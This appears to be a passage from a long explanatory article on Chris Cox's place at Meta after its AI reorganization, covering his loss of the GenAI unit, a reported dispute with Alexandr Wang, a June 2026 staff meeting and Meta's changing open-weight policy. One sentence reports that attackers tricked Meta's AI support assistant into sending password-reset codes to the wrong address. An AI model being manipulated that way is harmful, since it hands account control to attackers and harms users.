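Witman's account resolves most of the difficulty. Zuckerberg was already taking advice on a fresh start in April, but he had nobody to lead it until the Scale deal in June, and somebody had to run the GenAI unit in the meantime. Cox's memo shows that he still had the authority to reorganize the unit on May 27, but not that Zuckerberg expected him to keep the unit. No public evidence shows how much Cox knew about the conversations with Wang.

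The timing fits centralization at least as well as it fits dissatisfaction with Cox's performance. Cox seems to have lost the model, product and research teams together, on the day Meta announced Wang's appointment as head of MSL, rather than piece by piece as complaints about Llama 4 came in. If Cox's performance had been the urgent problem, Zuckerberg could have handed the unit to another Meta executive in April or May, but he waited until he could put an outsider in charge of everything.

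The timing counts against the claims that Zuckerberg dismissed Cox from the unit as soon as Llama 4 failed and that Cox lost it in December. It does not decide between the two explanations, which are largely compatible. Llama 4 disappointed Zuckerberg, he decided to rebuild Meta's AI work under new people, and the rebuilt organization took over what Cox had been running. Zuckerberg's statements support the first two steps, and the June memo documents most of the third. A centralization explanation that leaves out Llama 4 ignores what Zuckerberg has said about why he built the new lab.

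The two explanations differ only on whether Zuckerberg held Cox personally responsible, and the organization chart would look the same either way. Zuckerberg could have blamed Cox for Llama 4 and still trusted him with Instagram, so the fact that Cox kept the apps does not settle the question. In explaining the new lab, Zuckerberg has talked about a trajectory that "we" were on, and "we" could include Cox, Al-Dahle, the researchers or Zuckerberg himself.

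## What Cox has said and done about AI since the change

Cox does not seem to have spoken publicly about losing the GenAI unit, though he could say whether Zuckerberg blamed him for Llama 4. Web and news searches covering July 2025 to December 2026 turn up interviews about Meta's glasses and a leaked recording of him talking to staff, but no comment on the change. He also posts on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, and could have mentioned it there without news outlets noticing. His silence in the press is not evidence for either explanation of why he lost the unit.

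Cox is still chief product officer as of December 2026. Meta gives him that title in its biography. The AI duties listed there look out of date, but news reports from June 2026 also use the title.

Cox gave his best-documented interview since the reorganization on September 18, 2025, a date confirmed in Stocktwits' *Meta’s Chief Product Officer Has An Interesting Take On Smart Glasses* (2025). Meta had unveiled its $799 Ray-Ban Display glasses the day before. They have a small screen in one lens and respond to hand movements detected by a wristband. According to CNBC's *Meta's chief product officer on its latest AI smart glasses*, Cox predicted that glasses would be the next major wearable device and that people would talk to them, see with them and use gestures. He had shown a similar interest in March, when he told investors that native speech in Llama 4 would be a huge deal for the interface.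 CNBC's write-up does not mention his AI duties, but CNBC did not report that he had lost the AI unit until nearly three months later.

Cox also spoke to Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow about the glasses and "what AI should be doing for the public", according to the programme description for *Meta Platforms Chief Product Officer Chris Cox Talks Meta Connect*. The description does not mention the GenAI unit, but such a short summary could easily have left out a passing remark.

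Other Meta executives have spoken more openly. Wang gave his first interview about the new models in May 2026, to the Core Memory podcast (*Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*). In July, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, discussed what had gone wrong with Llama 4 in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026, *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*).

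### The dispute with Wang over data and priorities

On December 10, 2025, the day after CNBC's report, the New York Times reported that Cox and Bosworth had disagreed with Wang that autumn about what Meta's models should be for. According to Slashdot's summary, *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025), Cox and Bosworth wanted Wang's team to train Meta's new foundation model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve feeds and advertising. Wang thought Meta should catch up with OpenAI and Google before turning to products.

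The product side wanted faster improvements to advertising and the main apps, according to Storyboard18's *Tensions rise inside Meta’s AI push as Mark Zuckerberg, Alexndr Wang clash*. Advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue and so pays for the AI research. Meta also has a record, which its rivals lack, of what billions of people post, watch and click on. A model trained on that record might get better at predicting which post or advertisement will interest a given person, and even a small improvement would be worth a lot of money to a company of Meta's size.

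Bosworth has since made a related argument on the record. He told Kantrowitz that having a truly state-of-the-art model is "super important", but that "having that alone doesn't mean you win". He thought the most value would come from how companies use models. Cox has not explained his own position publicly, and his reasons may not be exactly the same as Bosworth's.

Wang was willing to delay the benefit to Meta's products in order to build a model that could compete with the best. The published accounts do not give his full reasoning, but the case for building the model first is obvious. A strong general model can improve many products later, and Meta had just seen with Llama 4 how a weak one holds back everything built on it. Tuning a model to rank short videos would also take months of researchers' time away from reasoning and coding, where Meta was behind.

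Both sides wanted a good model and better products, so their positions are closer than the talk of a clash suggests. They disagreed about which should come first. The right order depends on how much the product work would have slowed down the general model, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

The evidence for the dispute is thin. The Times article, *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*, relied on unnamed people for it, as it did for other claims about the lab. For example, it cites "two people with knowledge of the matter" for the claim that Zuckerberg wanted to keep Wang's group away from the company's bureaucracy. Retellings differ on how open the quarrel was. In Slashdot's summary, Wang privately told people in meetings that he disagreed with the two executives, while Storyboard18 describes a clash with them at a key strategy meeting. Futurism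 names only Cox as Wang's opponent, and it credits the Times, so it does not confirm the story independently.

Meta disputed another claim in the article, that it had asked Bosworth to cut $2 billion from the proposed budget of Reality Labs, its headset and glasses division, to pay for Wang's team. Slashdot's summary includes no denial of the claim about Cox, but this only slightly supports the claim, because companies often don't respond to reports about internal arguments.

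If the account is right, it fits CNBC's report on Cox's duties. By the autumn he was asking Wang's team for something, and Wang could refuse. He had become something like an important customer of Meta's model builders, with a strong interest in the result but no authority over the work.

The Times also reported that researchers in Wang's lab saw many Meta executives as interested only in social media. That is a poor description of Cox, who had said in March 2025 that he was spending almost all his time on generative AI. But by the autumn his remaining job was mostly social media, so he had good reason to argue for it.

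### What he told Instagram staff in June 2026

Cox's frankest known remarks about AI at Meta come from a meeting open to all Instagram employees in the second week of June 2026. A reporter heard a recording of the meeting for WIRED's *‘Tell Him He’s a Piece of Shit’*, which is mainly about discontent in another part of the company.

Meta had laid off about 8,000 people in May, a tenth of its workforce. It had also been moving engineers and product managers into Applied AI, a unit it formed in March to support the researchers at Meta Superintelligence Labs. By June, Applied AI had about 6,500 people. The engineers Meta selected had to join or leave the company, and some called themselves "draftees". Their work included writing difficult coding problems for training and testing models, which several found menial after years of building software.

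Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reported that Meta had reassigned between 30% and 50% of the engineers on core product, infrastructure and security teams, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*. Applied AI's head reported to Bosworth, so Cox had to keep Meta's apps running while engineers left for another executive's unit. On May 30, less than two weeks before Cox spoke, attackers took over Instagram accounts after reportedly finding that Meta's AI support assistant could be tricked into sending a password-reset code to the wrong email address.

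Meta had also begun recording the clicks and keystrokes of its US employees as training data for AI. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against this. Meta then let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions.

Cox called the environment "difficult" and "brutal" and spoke of the "insanity of this company" over the past few months. He praised the staff for launching features and serving around two billion users in conditions he compared to "running a marathon in the middle of a hailstorm". He added that the runner's teammate gets replaced, "and then we're recording you", evidently referring to the layoffs and transfers and to the keystroke programme. He summed this up as "It's like what the fuck," and repeated it after people laughed.

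Cox then said that he and other leaders had to reconnect with the company and "not be overearnest" about what AI can do. He told the staff that AI was neither "god" nor "the devil", and that it was both far less good and far less bad than they thought. He also said that it changed every week and "doesn't know what day of the week it is". The joke is partly true, because a language model has no clock and has the date only if the software around it supplies it.

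Nothing in the passages WIRED published connects Cox's remark to Wang, although the Times had reported six months earlier that Wang's lab wanted to build "godlike" superintelligence. Cox included himself among the leaders who had been too earnest. He had already urged similar patience on investors in March 2025, while he still ran the GenAI unit.

Cox was speaking privately to employees about what Meta had done to them in 2026, not about his own change of duties, and the published quotations do not mention Llama 4 or the GenAI unit. Other executives were just as blunt that month. The Next Web reported that Bosworth, whose organization included Applied AI, told staff that the AI reorganization had been "atrocious" and that morale was near the worst he had seen in 20 years. Cox's anger can therefore be explained without the events of 2025.

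The Next Web also credits one of Meta's "own product chiefs" with the idea that the company turned its engineering culture into collateral damage. WIRED's account of Cox's speech contains no such statement, though a reader could easily take the product chief to be Cox. Meta declined to comment to WIRED.

Zuckerberg responded to the unrest in a memo to staff that Friday. He admitted that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more", repeated a promise of no further mass layoffs that year, and said Meta would create other roles for people in Applied AI over the coming months. He also listed what Meta meant to build with its models, from "much more personalized Instagram and Facebook experiences" to agents that work around the clock on a user's behalf. So Zuckerberg still wanted the app improvements that Cox and Bosworth had reportedly pressed for, though the memo does not show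 whether he agreed with them on the timing.

### Meta's release policy after Llama 4

Cox had been one of Meta's main public advocates of open release. Meta began to qualify that policy in July 2025, a month after it moved his AI teams to Wang. In a letter published that month, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be "shared with the world as broadly as possible", but he also warned of new safety risks and said Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Outsiders could no longer assume that Meta would publish the weights of its best model, though Zuckerberg had not ruled out further open models.

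Behemoth was the first large model that Meta held back. That decision was one of the first moves by Wang's group, according to the unnamed insiders in *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Meta held the model back because it performed poorly, not for safety reasons.

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI effort, in April 2026 and did not publish the weights. In August it released Muse Glimmer, whose weights outsiders can download. Meta now decides model by model whether to release the weights, whereas every main Llama release that Cox promoted had been open-weight.

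Meta also has a new reason to keep some models closed. In September 2026 Zuckerberg launched Meta Enterprise Platform to sell Muse and Meta's other AI tools to businesses, and hired CJ Desai, chief executive of the database company MongoDB, to run it (Dina, 2026, *Next major pillar*). A business that can download a model can run it without paying Meta for access, so publishing the weights of the best model would undercut those sales.

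That is a change from the reasoning Jon Markman, a Forbes contributor, sees behind Llama. According to The Next Web, Markman thinks Zuckerberg gave Llama away because he expected models to become commodities and thought the lasting value would lie in data and in reaching users. If so, Meta lost little by giving its models away. A company building a business to sell access to its models presumably expects the models themselves to be valuable.

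Wang's lab complicates Cox's main argument, that publishing weights helps Meta hire top researchers. Meta filled the lab with prominent researchers from OpenAI and Google, which keep their leading models closed, and its first major release was closed too. Meta also paid these researchers lavishly, so openness may still help with hiring, but their arrival shows that Meta could recruit well without promising to publish everything.

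Published accounts of the later release decisions do not describe any role for Cox, and he is not known to have said publicly whether he agrees with keeping Muse Spark closed.
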